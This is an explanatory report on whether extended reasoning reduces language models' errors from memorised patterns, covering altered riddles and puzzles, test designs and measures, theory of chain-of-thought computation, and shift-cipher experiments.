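# Does extended reasoning reduce language models' errors from memorised patterns?

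## What are memorised-pattern errors, and what does it mean for a model to think longer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a well-known question when the user has asked a slightly different one. A common example is a riddle about a surgeon. In the usual version, a father and son are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon looks at the boy and refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The listener has to explain how this is possible, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle is about fifty years old, but over 70% of the volunteers in the first study reported by Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022) still missed that answer.

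If the text is changed to state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, nothing remains to solve. Yet in 2025 a team at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, tested models on altered ethical dilemmas and found that they still replied that the surgeon is the mother. An anonymous user gave the chatbot made by the French company Mistral AI an even blunter prompt, about an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", and got the reply that the key was to recognise that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

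A memorised-pattern error is a wrong answer that follows a text, solution or habit frequent in training instead of the question asked. In this report, the original is the well-known problem, and a variant is a version edited to test whether the model responds to the change. An obvious remedy is to have the model reason at length before it answers. Judging whether that should work requires knowing where the errors come from and what the extra reasoning consists of.

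### Why familiar texts weigh so heavily

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, appends it, and repeats the computation on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

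$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training sets these probabilities. The model predicts each token in a huge body of human writing from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. A passage that occurs once in the training text changes the weights slightly, but a riddle that thousands of websites repeat in nearly the same words changes them thousands of times, each time making the same ending more probable.

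In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of thirty popular riddles so that a plain, literal answer suffices. One of the originals describes a cowboy who arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there, and still leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the variant he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Only one word out of twenty has changed, and the other nineteen led up to the horse in the training text. The model therefore answers correctly only if "Monday" shifts the probabilities towards the literal answer more than the other words shift them towards the horse.

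This pull is useful most of the time, because two questions that share nineteen words out of twenty usually have the same answer. A model that ignored the resemblance would probably do worse on everyday requests. Researchers call a question out-of-distribution when it differs in some stated respect from the examples a model was trained on. Variants are an odd case because their wording is very close to the training text and only the answer they require differs greatly from it.

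### Forms of the error

The mother in the altered surgeon riddle is a recalled answer. The model attaches the usual ending to a text that rules it out.

A model can also recall a method of solution and apply it where it does not fit. In May 2025 the GitHub user simonw (2025) gave the "emphatically male" prompt to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The reply began by saying that the riddle "plays on assumptions about gender roles and family structures", and then offered explanations. The model treats the text as a puzzle with a hidden assumption. The text has none, so the approach is wrong whatever explanation follows. Fascendini and colleagues record the approach separately from accuracy, noting for each response whether the model took the question at face value or applied a trick. A model that explained the cowboy's Monday departure by naming the horse Monday would be using the riddle's method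 without its stock answer.

Other errors occur without a puzzle, when the model writes a more probable string of words instead of the correct one. Suppose a user asks for an exact copy of the sentence "The early bird catches the word", and the model writes "worm". It made this error because the proverb's usual ending was more probable than the word in the prompt, not because it confused the task with another. The same error can occur when a model decodes a cipher or reverses a list, if the correct output is an unlikely piece of text.

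A repeated-pattern error is a memorised-pattern error in which the model continues a sequence that recurs in training, or earlier in the prompt, when told or required not to. For example, if a prompt gives the series "red, blue, red, blue, red" and asks for a next word that breaks the alternation, answering "blue" is a repeated-pattern error. So is reciting all seven days of the week after a request to leave out Thursday. The model can make the colour error even if that series never appeared in training, because it has learned to continue whatever repeats.

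These errors are easy to confuse with verbatim memorisation, missing knowledge and simple slips. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word, which Fascendini and colleagues check by giving a model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. This ability is not itself an error. A model might complete the surgeon riddle perfectly and still answer the variant correctly, while another that has retained only the gist answers "mother". Missing knowledge means the model lacks a fact it needs, such as a rare drug interaction that was not in its training data, whereas the altered riddle contains everything the answer requires. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408 has most likely made a simple slip, since no familiar text leads to 418.

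It can be hard to tell a memorised-pattern error from a slip. A wrong number in a maths problem may be a slip, or it may be the right answer to the textbook version of the problem. The best sign of a memorised-pattern error is that the wrong answer would have been correct for a better-known question, but a single case is weak evidence without a controlled comparison.

### From step-by-step prompts to reasoning models

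A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The model writes these steps one token at a time, as it does the answer, and computes each token from the text before it. It may therefore compute the answer from several hundred words of intermediate steps as well as the prompt.

Early attempts to obtain such steps relied on training models with explanations written by people, which was expensive. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to 2022, when researchers found that a model prompted to think step by step would write out steps and often reach better answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Models tended to follow one approach to the end, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Some researchers therefore added steps in which the model checks itself, and others sampled several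 chains of thought and looked for the answer on which they agreed.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example, but OpenAI did not publish its chains of thought or training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its weights and training procedure, though not its training data, so R1 is the reasoning model whose training outsiders know the most about.

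DeepSeek began with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a general model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It used this to make a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. The prompt asked for reasoning in one marked block and an answer in another, and fixed rules scored each output for a correct answer and the right format. As training went on, the average response grew longer, and the model began to go back over what it had written, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively".

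R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched language halfway. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on cleaned-up chains and then ran reinforcement learning again, this time with a reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained the base model afresh on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning covered a wider range of requests. DeepSeek scored the mathematics, code and logic with rules, and the rest with learned reward models.

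A rule that checks the final answer gives the same reward to a correct answer whether the model recalled it or derived it. It is therefore not obvious in advance that this kind of training should make a model notice an edited question. However, Marjanović and colleagues report that an ordinary model's chains of reasoning usually contain little exploration and that it cannot back out of a failed approach, while a reasoning model tries several approaches and verifies them. They call these chains "thoughts" without claiming that they resemble human thought, and the same caution applies to "thinking", the developers' usual word.

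### Adjustable thinking

Extended reasoning, also called test-time reasoning or thinking, means spending more tokens on a chain of thought when answering. A model with thinking turned on writes this chain before its answer, and the same model can also run without it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, a model that answers in a single pass has no scratch work to check and no chance to change its approach, and thinking removes that constraint.

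A model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, depending on the difficulty of the problem, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Users choose an effort level, which for OpenAI's models in mid-2026 could run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh", though not every model accepted every level. The level controls the amount of reasoning only loosely, because the model still spends fewer tokens on easier tasks. In Anthropic's products, it also affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies its work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, so a gain from higher effort there may not come from longer thinking.

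Thinking has become harder to switch off on the strongest models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came with an on/off control in April 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google’s new Gemini 2.5 Flash model* (2025), and Google Cloud still documents an "off" setting for it. Google moved to a scale of thinking levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its *Gemini thinking* lists no "off" level for that series. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has four levels, starting at "low". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists which GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models accept a thinking setting of "none", and Anthropic also documents which Claude models allow thinking to be switched off.

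| Developer | Thinking can be off | No off setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 (up to high effort); Claude Sonnet 5.5 (up-front thinking only, up to high effort) | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 series, Gemini 4 Neon |

Some models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3, also have a switch for thinking, but turning it off does not guarantee an answer without reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) disabled thinking in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which removed its separate reasoning block. They still found explicit steps of inference in the visible text of 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Such reasoning was rarest on yes-or-no questions. Comparing a model with thinking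 on and off therefore often means comparing a long chain of thought with a short one.

### Three questions in one

Whether extended reasoning prevents memorised-pattern errors is really three questions, and the evidence may answer them differently.

Comparing a reasoning model with another model doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairly close match because they share a base model, but all their later training differed. If R1 makes fewer errors, the cause could be the chain of thought it writes, or a change from training that would remain even without one. Models from different companies also differ in size, data and release date, and a recent model's training data may include a published variant of a test problem.

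Researchers can test the effect of thinking by comparing the same model with thinking on and off. The weights stay fixed, so any difference can be attributed much more directly to the chain of thought. Researchers cannot make this comparison on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, where the nearest substitute is to compare low and high reasoning effort.

To test whether more thinking keeps helping, studies have to vary the length of the reasoning and not just switch it on or off. Switching it on could help a lot even if extending it adds nothing or does harm. A model might detect the changed word within its first hundred tokens of reasoning and gain nothing from the next ten thousand. It might also interpret the variant correctly at first, then revert to the familiar answer as it continues reasoning.

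## How can a test tell recall from reasoning?

A correct answer to a famous riddle reveals little, because the model may have remembered it rather than worked it out. One wrong answer to a variant is also weak evidence, so researchers compare a model's accuracy across sets of problems that differ in a controlled way. In each kind of comparison, a failure could still have an explanation other than recall.

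### Editing a known problem

The mildest edit to a problem changes its numbers but not the method for solving it. The best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turns 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school-level word problems, into templates and fills each one with new names and numbers 50 times. A model that has stored the published answers should do worse on the new questions, while one that works out the answers should do about equally well on both sets. This holds only if the new numbers are as easy to work with as the old ones. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new numbers tended to be larger. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely, so accuracy could fall even if the model had memorised nothing.

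Checking which wrong answers a model gives avoids part of this problem, because a slip in reasoning rarely produces the original question's answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved without writing any reasoning, changed one number in each, and counted how often the model still gave the old answer. The largest of their three models, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gave the old answer on 32% of the English problems without a chain of thought and 20% with one, scored over ten attempts per problem. Both figures are somewhat too high, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

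Other edits keep nearly all the words but change the answer. In one riddle used by Fascendini and colleagues, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the rope isn't tied to anything. In the variant, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away. Difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain a wrong answer to the variant, but unclear wording might. Fascendini and colleagues therefore gave the same items to 100 people, who got about four-fifths of the variants right.

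In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered hard puzzles to make them trivial. In one of their 97 originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start at 1, 0 and 2, and each meeting shifts them equally, since it lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two. If all the chameleons were one colour, two counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal. The variant starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off until every chameleon is maroon.

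The variant is easier than the original, so added difficulty cannot explain a fall in accuracy. But accuracy doesn't detect all recall, because a model can reach the right answer with a memorised argument. OpenAI's o1 answered the chameleon variant correctly by reusing the original's remainder argument and finding that it no longer ruled the outcome out. It never showed how the chameleons would reach that outcome.

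A model might handle a problem badly even if people find it easy. To check this, Malek and colleagues made reworded controls for 64 of the variants. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. If a model solves the football version but fails the chameleon version, the most likely cause is the chameleon version's resemblance to the original puzzle. This comparison assumes that the control is as hard as the variant. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the controls, which people then checked, and both models were also tested on them, so the phrasing may have suited those models.

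Rewording questions can also be a test by itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewords 100 questions from MMLU, a large public multiple-choice exam, and assumes that a model that only reasons would lose no accuracy. That assumption seems too strict, because an indirect description can be harder to understand than a plain one.

### Three measures

These designs yield three numbers. The variant gap compares originals with variants, and the familiarity penalty compares reworded controls with variants:

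$$\text{variant gap}=A_{\text{originals}}-A_{\text{variants}}$$

$$\text{familiarity penalty}=A_{\text{controls}}-A_{\text{variants}}$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy on each set. The matching share describes the errors:

$$\text{matching share}=\frac{\text{wrong answers to variants that repeat the original's answer}}{\text{all wrong answers to variants}}$$

Suppose researchers run one model with thinking off and on and get the following results. The numbers are invented.

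| Invented example | Originals | Variants | Controls | Variant gap | Familiarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 90% | 40% | 60% | 50 points | 20 points |
| Thinking on | 95% | 75% | 85% | 20 points | 10 points |

The variant gap falls by 30 points and the familiarity penalty by only 10, because the gap also includes the difference in accuracy between originals and controls, which was 30 points with thinking off and 10 with thinking on. That difference is large when memory helps the model on the originals, or when the model is poor at the logic of the controls. Thinking can shrink it by improving the model's logic without making the model less prone to recall. In the example, thinking raises accuracy by 35 points on the variants and 25 on the controls, so only about 10 points of the gain on the variants are specific to the familiar wording.

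Thinking can reduce the familiarity penalty when it is measured as a difference in error rates, yet slightly increase it when it is measured as a ratio. With thinking off, the model makes 60 errors per hundred variants and 40 per hundred controls, a difference of 20 points and a ratio of 1.5. With thinking on, it makes 25 and 15, a difference of 10 points and a ratio of about 1.7. A study should therefore report all three accuracies.

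A model can also have a familiarity penalty without a variant gap. On Malek and colleagues' 64 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 73% on originals, 75% on variants and 80% on controls. The familiar wording may have lowered the model's score on the variants by 5 points, but the variants were so much easier than the originals that the gap disappeared.

The matching share identifies recalled answers more directly, but it doesn't measure how many there are. If 48 of 60 errors match the original's answer with thinking off, and 20 of 25 with thinking on (again invented), the share stays at 80% while the number of recalled answers falls by more than half. The share also misses errors in which the model recalls a method and reaches a new wrong answer. Fascendini and colleagues record whether a response applied a trick, which includes these errors too.

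### Changing the options or the rules

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used an edit that works on multiple-choice exams in any subject. It replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model can no longer pick the option whose words it associates with the question. It has to reject all the others, which is harder than recognising one. Exam writers also often include this option but seldom make it the correct one, so a model may have learned to avoid it. That would also be a memorised-pattern error, but the pattern would come from exams in general and not from the particular question. Average accuracy fell by 57% of its original value on MMLU and by 50% on a university-entrance exam that had never been public, where memory of published questions can hardly explain the fall.

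Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of eleven tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that counts list positions from one, and addition in base 9. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the base-9 example 75 + 48. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. Five plus eight is thirteen, which is one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Seven plus four plus the carried 1 is twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 134. A model that answers 123 has added in the usual base 10.

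A model might also fail because it doesn't understand the rule. Wu and colleagues checked this with a simpler question, such as which number follows 28 in base 9 (it is 30). A model that passes this check but fails the sum understands the rule but doesn't apply it reliably. Sums in base 9 may also be harder, because they have slightly more digits on average. However, the models of 2023 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 8 and 16 are further from 10 but much more common in writing about computers, so familiarity explains this result better than difficulty.

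### Deleting what the answer depends on

A deletion test checks for correct answers that the model should have been unable to give, whereas the tests so far check for wrong ones. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied a deletion test to 53 published puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. The puzzles give an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and ask for translations of new phrases. The examples contain everything a solver needs.

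For each example in a puzzle, Majmudar and Filatova counted the questions that needed a word found only in that example, then deleted the example with the highest count. In 46 puzzles, this left at least one question without a word it needed. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), which two questions need. The researchers made a second version of every puzzle by deleting an example at random. They instructed the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if a question could not be solved.

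The models seldom declined the altered puzzles. Of the 106, GPT-5.4 declined none, Gemini 3 Flash declined two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 21. These counts exclude puzzles that the model had already declined in their original form. Claude declined about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one, so the missing information was probably not the reason.

Majmudar and Filatova then used Gemini to check whether the altered puzzles still supported the original answers. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an altered version it had labelled unsolvable as on the original. On the Cherokee puzzle, it scored 0.70 on the original and 0.90 on the altered version.

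This is weaker evidence of recall than it may seem, because the scores cover whole puzzles and most questions survive the deletion. On one of the 21 puzzles, Gemini scored zero both times. The clearest cases are five puzzles, on Estonian, Welsh, Swedish, Old English and Ilokano, where it answered everything correctly after the deletion. A model could know these languages from other training text without having seen the puzzles. A solver can also guess some missing words. If a Pali sentence contains "king", "village's", "god" and one unknown word, that word is very probably "is". It is much harder to guess the Pali word for "is", *hoti*, when translating into Pali.

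Majmudar and Filatova leave open whether memory of the answers, knowledge of the language or inference explains the results. With every example removed, the models still scored between 0.15 and 0.27, so they can answer some questions without the examples. Gemini's average fell from 0.73 to 0.66 after the targeted deletions, so it made some use of what was removed. Because the study did not compare thinking on with thinking off, it cannot show whether longer reasoning would make a model notice that something is missing.

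### Asking for the text itself

Fascendini and colleagues tested directly whether a model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and scoring how closely its continuation followed the real wording. They chose 40% after a pilot. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60% little remained except a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model can guess.

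The better a model could complete the text of a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the variant. General ability should help with both, so this is good evidence that memory caused some of the errors. But memorising a riddle does not make the errors inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Claude solved 35% of the variants and Gemini solved 86%.

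A poor completion doesn't prove that a riddle is unfamiliar either. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the thirty riddles nearly verbatim, but closely paraphrased many others. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction, which would exclude these paraphrases.

### Flaws that imitate or hide an effect

The only way to test directly whether extended reasoning reduces these errors is to compare the same model with thinking on and off. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models without thinking, so they did not test this directly. The items also have to be hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect. If a model scores 99% on both variants and controls, the measured familiarity penalty is close to zero, but harder items might still reveal one.

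Some variants have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the literal explanation of the cowboy's departure on Monday, but he could also leave that day on a horse named after another day. They scored all responses with both a strict and a permissive answer key and found the same overall pattern.

Readers who take the edit for a typing error are harder to deal with. A person who receives a slightly garbled version of the surgeon riddle may reasonably answer the riddle the sender seems to have meant, and a model may do the same. Reworded controls do not solve this, because they resemble no famous puzzle and so nobody suspects a typing error in them. The misreading therefore affects only the edited riddles and is counted as part of the familiarity penalty. Stating in the prompt that the wording is intentional would help.

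A model that reasons at length may reach a token or time limit before it answers, as Qwen3.5 repeatedly did when Fascendini and colleagues tried it with thinking on. Marking these responses wrong makes thinking look worse than it is, but dropping them probably makes it look better than it is, because the longest chains of reasoning tend to occur on the hardest items. Malek and colleagues note that critics of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, objected that it may have ignored token limits and that some of its puzzles had no solution.

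Malek and colleagues put their variants online, so later models could be trained on them. A retest is therefore fairer with newly written variants.

Finally, many of these sets are small. With 64 items, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and o3's penalty of 5 points amounts to about three puzzles, which could easily be chance. Producing many versions of each item helps less than one might expect, because a model that finds one version hard will often find the others hard too. The 5,000 variants in *GSM-Symbolic*, for example, come from only 100 questions. *GSM-Symbolic* compared scores on its 50 sets of variants with the score on the original questions, and treated that original score as exact. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for differences between questions, only 8 of the 20 models they retested showed a statistically significant change.

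## Why might writing out steps weaken a memorised answer?

There are two reasons to expect a chain of thought to help. Writing out steps lets a model compute answers it could not compute in one go, so it relies less on memory. The steps can also bring out evidence in the question against the familiar answer. Both reasons hold only if the steps are mostly correct, which is harder to achieve in a longer chain.

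### What one pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all the positions in the text in parallel, but it can build only on the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can perform before it produces the next token. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it adds no layers. But when the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can continue from it.

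When a long list of instructions repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row, the natural way to find where one cup ends up is to track the row after every instruction. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an abstract version of this task. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement could solve it, but those that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time in most conditions, no better than guessing among five positions. The paper also proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of *T* logic gates if it writes *T* steps, one for each gate.

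In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for arithmetic expressions with many operations and brackets. A transformer of fixed depth cannot answer all of these directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression, but a five-layer transformer of constant size can if it writes out one operation at a time. When they trained small models, three layers were enough for near-perfect accuracy with written steps, while deeper models trained to answer directly often failed. The models that wrote steps also did well on expressions longer than any in their training data, so they cannot have memorised those answers.

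The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that taking steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, perhaps ten for a thousand tokens, adds little to what a transformer can compute. If the steps grow in proportion to the length itself, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time.

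These proofs describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they assume that the network stores numbers with limited precision. Most of the claims about what a single pass cannot do also rest on a conjecture about circuits that was widely believed but unproved when the papers appeared. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also requires an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers.

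A newer theorem applies to any transformer, however it was trained. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that if filler replaces a model's chain of thought, its accuracy can't exceed the best that a fixed-depth circuit could achieve on the task. They tested this on problems where a series of rotations leaves an object in one of 60 orientations. Small transformers trained for the task tracked up to 128 rotations perfectly with their chains, but scored between 1.5% and 1.9% with filler, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, got 62% right on four rotations with its chain and at most 3% without it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points.

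The same limit appears when a model cannot answer from memory. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to infer a hidden rule from successive rows of cells and predict a later row, then tested it only on rules absent from training. The model predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time, the row after that 40% of the time, and rows further ahead less than 25% of the time. When it learned to write out the rows in between, it was nearly perfect up to four rows ahead.

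These results matter for memorised-pattern errors when the correct answer takes many dependent steps. A model that cannot compute such an answer in one pass still has to output something, and a remembered answer is likely. That could explain errors on some altered maths problems, but not on most of the altered riddles. Counting three days from Friday to Monday takes very little serial work, and the altered surgeon riddle takes almost none. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) starts from the same distinction and predicts large gains on tasks that need many serial steps, but no gain or even a loss on tasks that need few, because the extra tokens would only add noise. Its findings agree with Sprague and colleagues' 2025 review of more than 100 papers, which found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

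Steps can also serve as notes. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial languages in which distant parts of a text depend on one another. A model that sees only recent tokens loses earlier information unless its window grows in proportion to the whole text, but a small running note lets it generate the language exactly. The note helps by preserving information, without adding computing power. A short riddle fits in the model's window, so no information is lost this way, although the model can still give a changed word too little weight.

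### Habit against evidence

A useful way to think about that weight is to treat the answer as a bet. Before it takes the edit into account, the model favours the memorised answer by some odds, called the prior odds. The edited wording is evidence for another answer, and its strength is a ratio: how probable this wording would be if the memorised answer were right, compared with how probable it would be if the other answer were right. Bayes' rule combines the two:

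$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{memorised answer is right})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{other answer is right})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of the memorised answer, that the cowboy's horse is called Friday. In the variant he leaves on Monday, and a quick reading of that word counts 5 to 1 against the memorised answer. The odds fall to 20 × 1/5, or 4 to 1 in favour, so the model still gives that answer. Now suppose the model first writes out that three days after Friday is Monday, so the dates already make sense. If this counts a further 20 to 1 against the memorised answer, the odds become 4 × 1/20, or 5 to 1 in favour of the literal answer.

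Programs often pick the model's most likely token, in which case odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer produce it every time, just as odds of 20 to 1 would. The model may therefore seem to have ignored the edit even though the edit has made the right answer more likely. In this example, the answer changes only when the evidence for the right answer passes 20 to 1, so a few well-chosen steps could have a large effect.

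But more steps do not necessarily provide more evidence. The two ratios multiply to 100 only if the second step adds information that the first did not contain. Writing "he leaves on Monday" ten times adds almost nothing after the first. The memorised pattern can also shape the steps, in which case a longer chain may contain more reasons for the wrong answer.

This account describes behaviour and does not imply that the network stores or multiplies odds. Researchers can still use it to estimate what a model favours. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives models coded text designed to give no evidence for one key over another, and asks which key produced it. The answers should therefore reflect the model's prior preferences.

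### When the steps are unreliable

A model can make a mistake at any step. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are correct is $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred.

This weakens the evidence that a chain provides. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a chain containing a mistake is equally likely to end at any of the nine wrong ones. The ten-step chain reaches the right answer 90% of the time and any particular wrong answer about 1% of the time, so the evidence for its conclusion is roughly 85 to 1. That is enough to outweigh prior odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the memorised answer. The hundred-step chain reaches each wrong answer about 7% of the time, so the evidence for its conclusion is only about 5 to 1, and the memorised answer is again more likely.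 Someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations might reasonably prefer the usual answer for the same reason.

The calculation underestimates accuracy if the model checks its work, as reasoning models often do, and overestimates it if later steps are harder than earlier ones. On the rotation problems of He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations. If every rotation carried the same independent risk of error, it would have scored about 38% on eight. It scored 29%, and no more than 7.5% on longer series.

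### The shift-cipher experiments

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how memorisation, probability and unreliable steps combine in a single task. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. All three models are now old, and none was a reasoning model in the current sense, so they wrote out steps because the prompt asked them to.

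The task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding moves each letter back 13 places, so f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y. The prompt showed the model this example and asked it to decode a new string one letter at a time, then write the result.

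The cipher let the researchers separately vary the probability of the answer, the chance of memorisation and the difficulty of the task. For probability, they used seven-letter strings ranging from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", ranked by the probability that an older model, GPT-2, assigned them. The chance of memorisation depends on the size of the shift, because rot-13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, is by far the most common shift on the web. Difficulty also depends on the shift, since a larger one means counting further through the alphabet, but a shift of 25 is easy because moving one place forward undoes it. The hardest shift is therefore 13, where difficulty should lower accuracy and memorisation should raise it.

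GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly at most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32% accuracy with them. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again as the shift approached 25. The fall is consistent with unreliable counting, and the jump suggests memorisation. The other two models showed similar trends. In a statistical model of GPT-4's individual answers, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the distance to count each had a significant effect.

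Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer, for 100 strings in each of four conditions:

| Strings and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 53% |
| Probable, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 70% |
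| Improbable, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 8% |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 26% |

On probable words in rot-13, 55 of the 70 correct answers followed incorrect steps. If the steps spell "staz" and the correct word is "stay", a preference for real words corrects the mistake. The same preference causes errors when the correct string is improbable. In rot-4, GPT-4 spelled out 21 improbable strings correctly in its steps but gave a different final answer for 14 of them. These 14 are the clearest memorised-pattern errors in the experiment, because the model had already written every letter correctly.

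When its written steps were wrong, GPT-4 still recovered 19 improbable strings in rot-13 but only one in rot-4. A preference for real words cannot explain this difference. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13 the model could also go directly from the coded text to the answer by memory, and that it weighed this answer against the written steps. This is consistent with the idea that a model's answer depends on both memorised habit and the evidence in its steps, but they did not examine the network's internal workings.

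The researchers used two other prompts to investigate the errors. The first replaced letters with numbers, so GPT-4 had to shift a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11. It was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic. The second kept the letters but numbered the alphabet and showed the subtraction. GPT-4 was more accurate with this prompt than with the plain letter-by-letter one, but its accuracy still peaked at rot-13, so the clearer steps had reduced the influence of the familiar shift without removing it.

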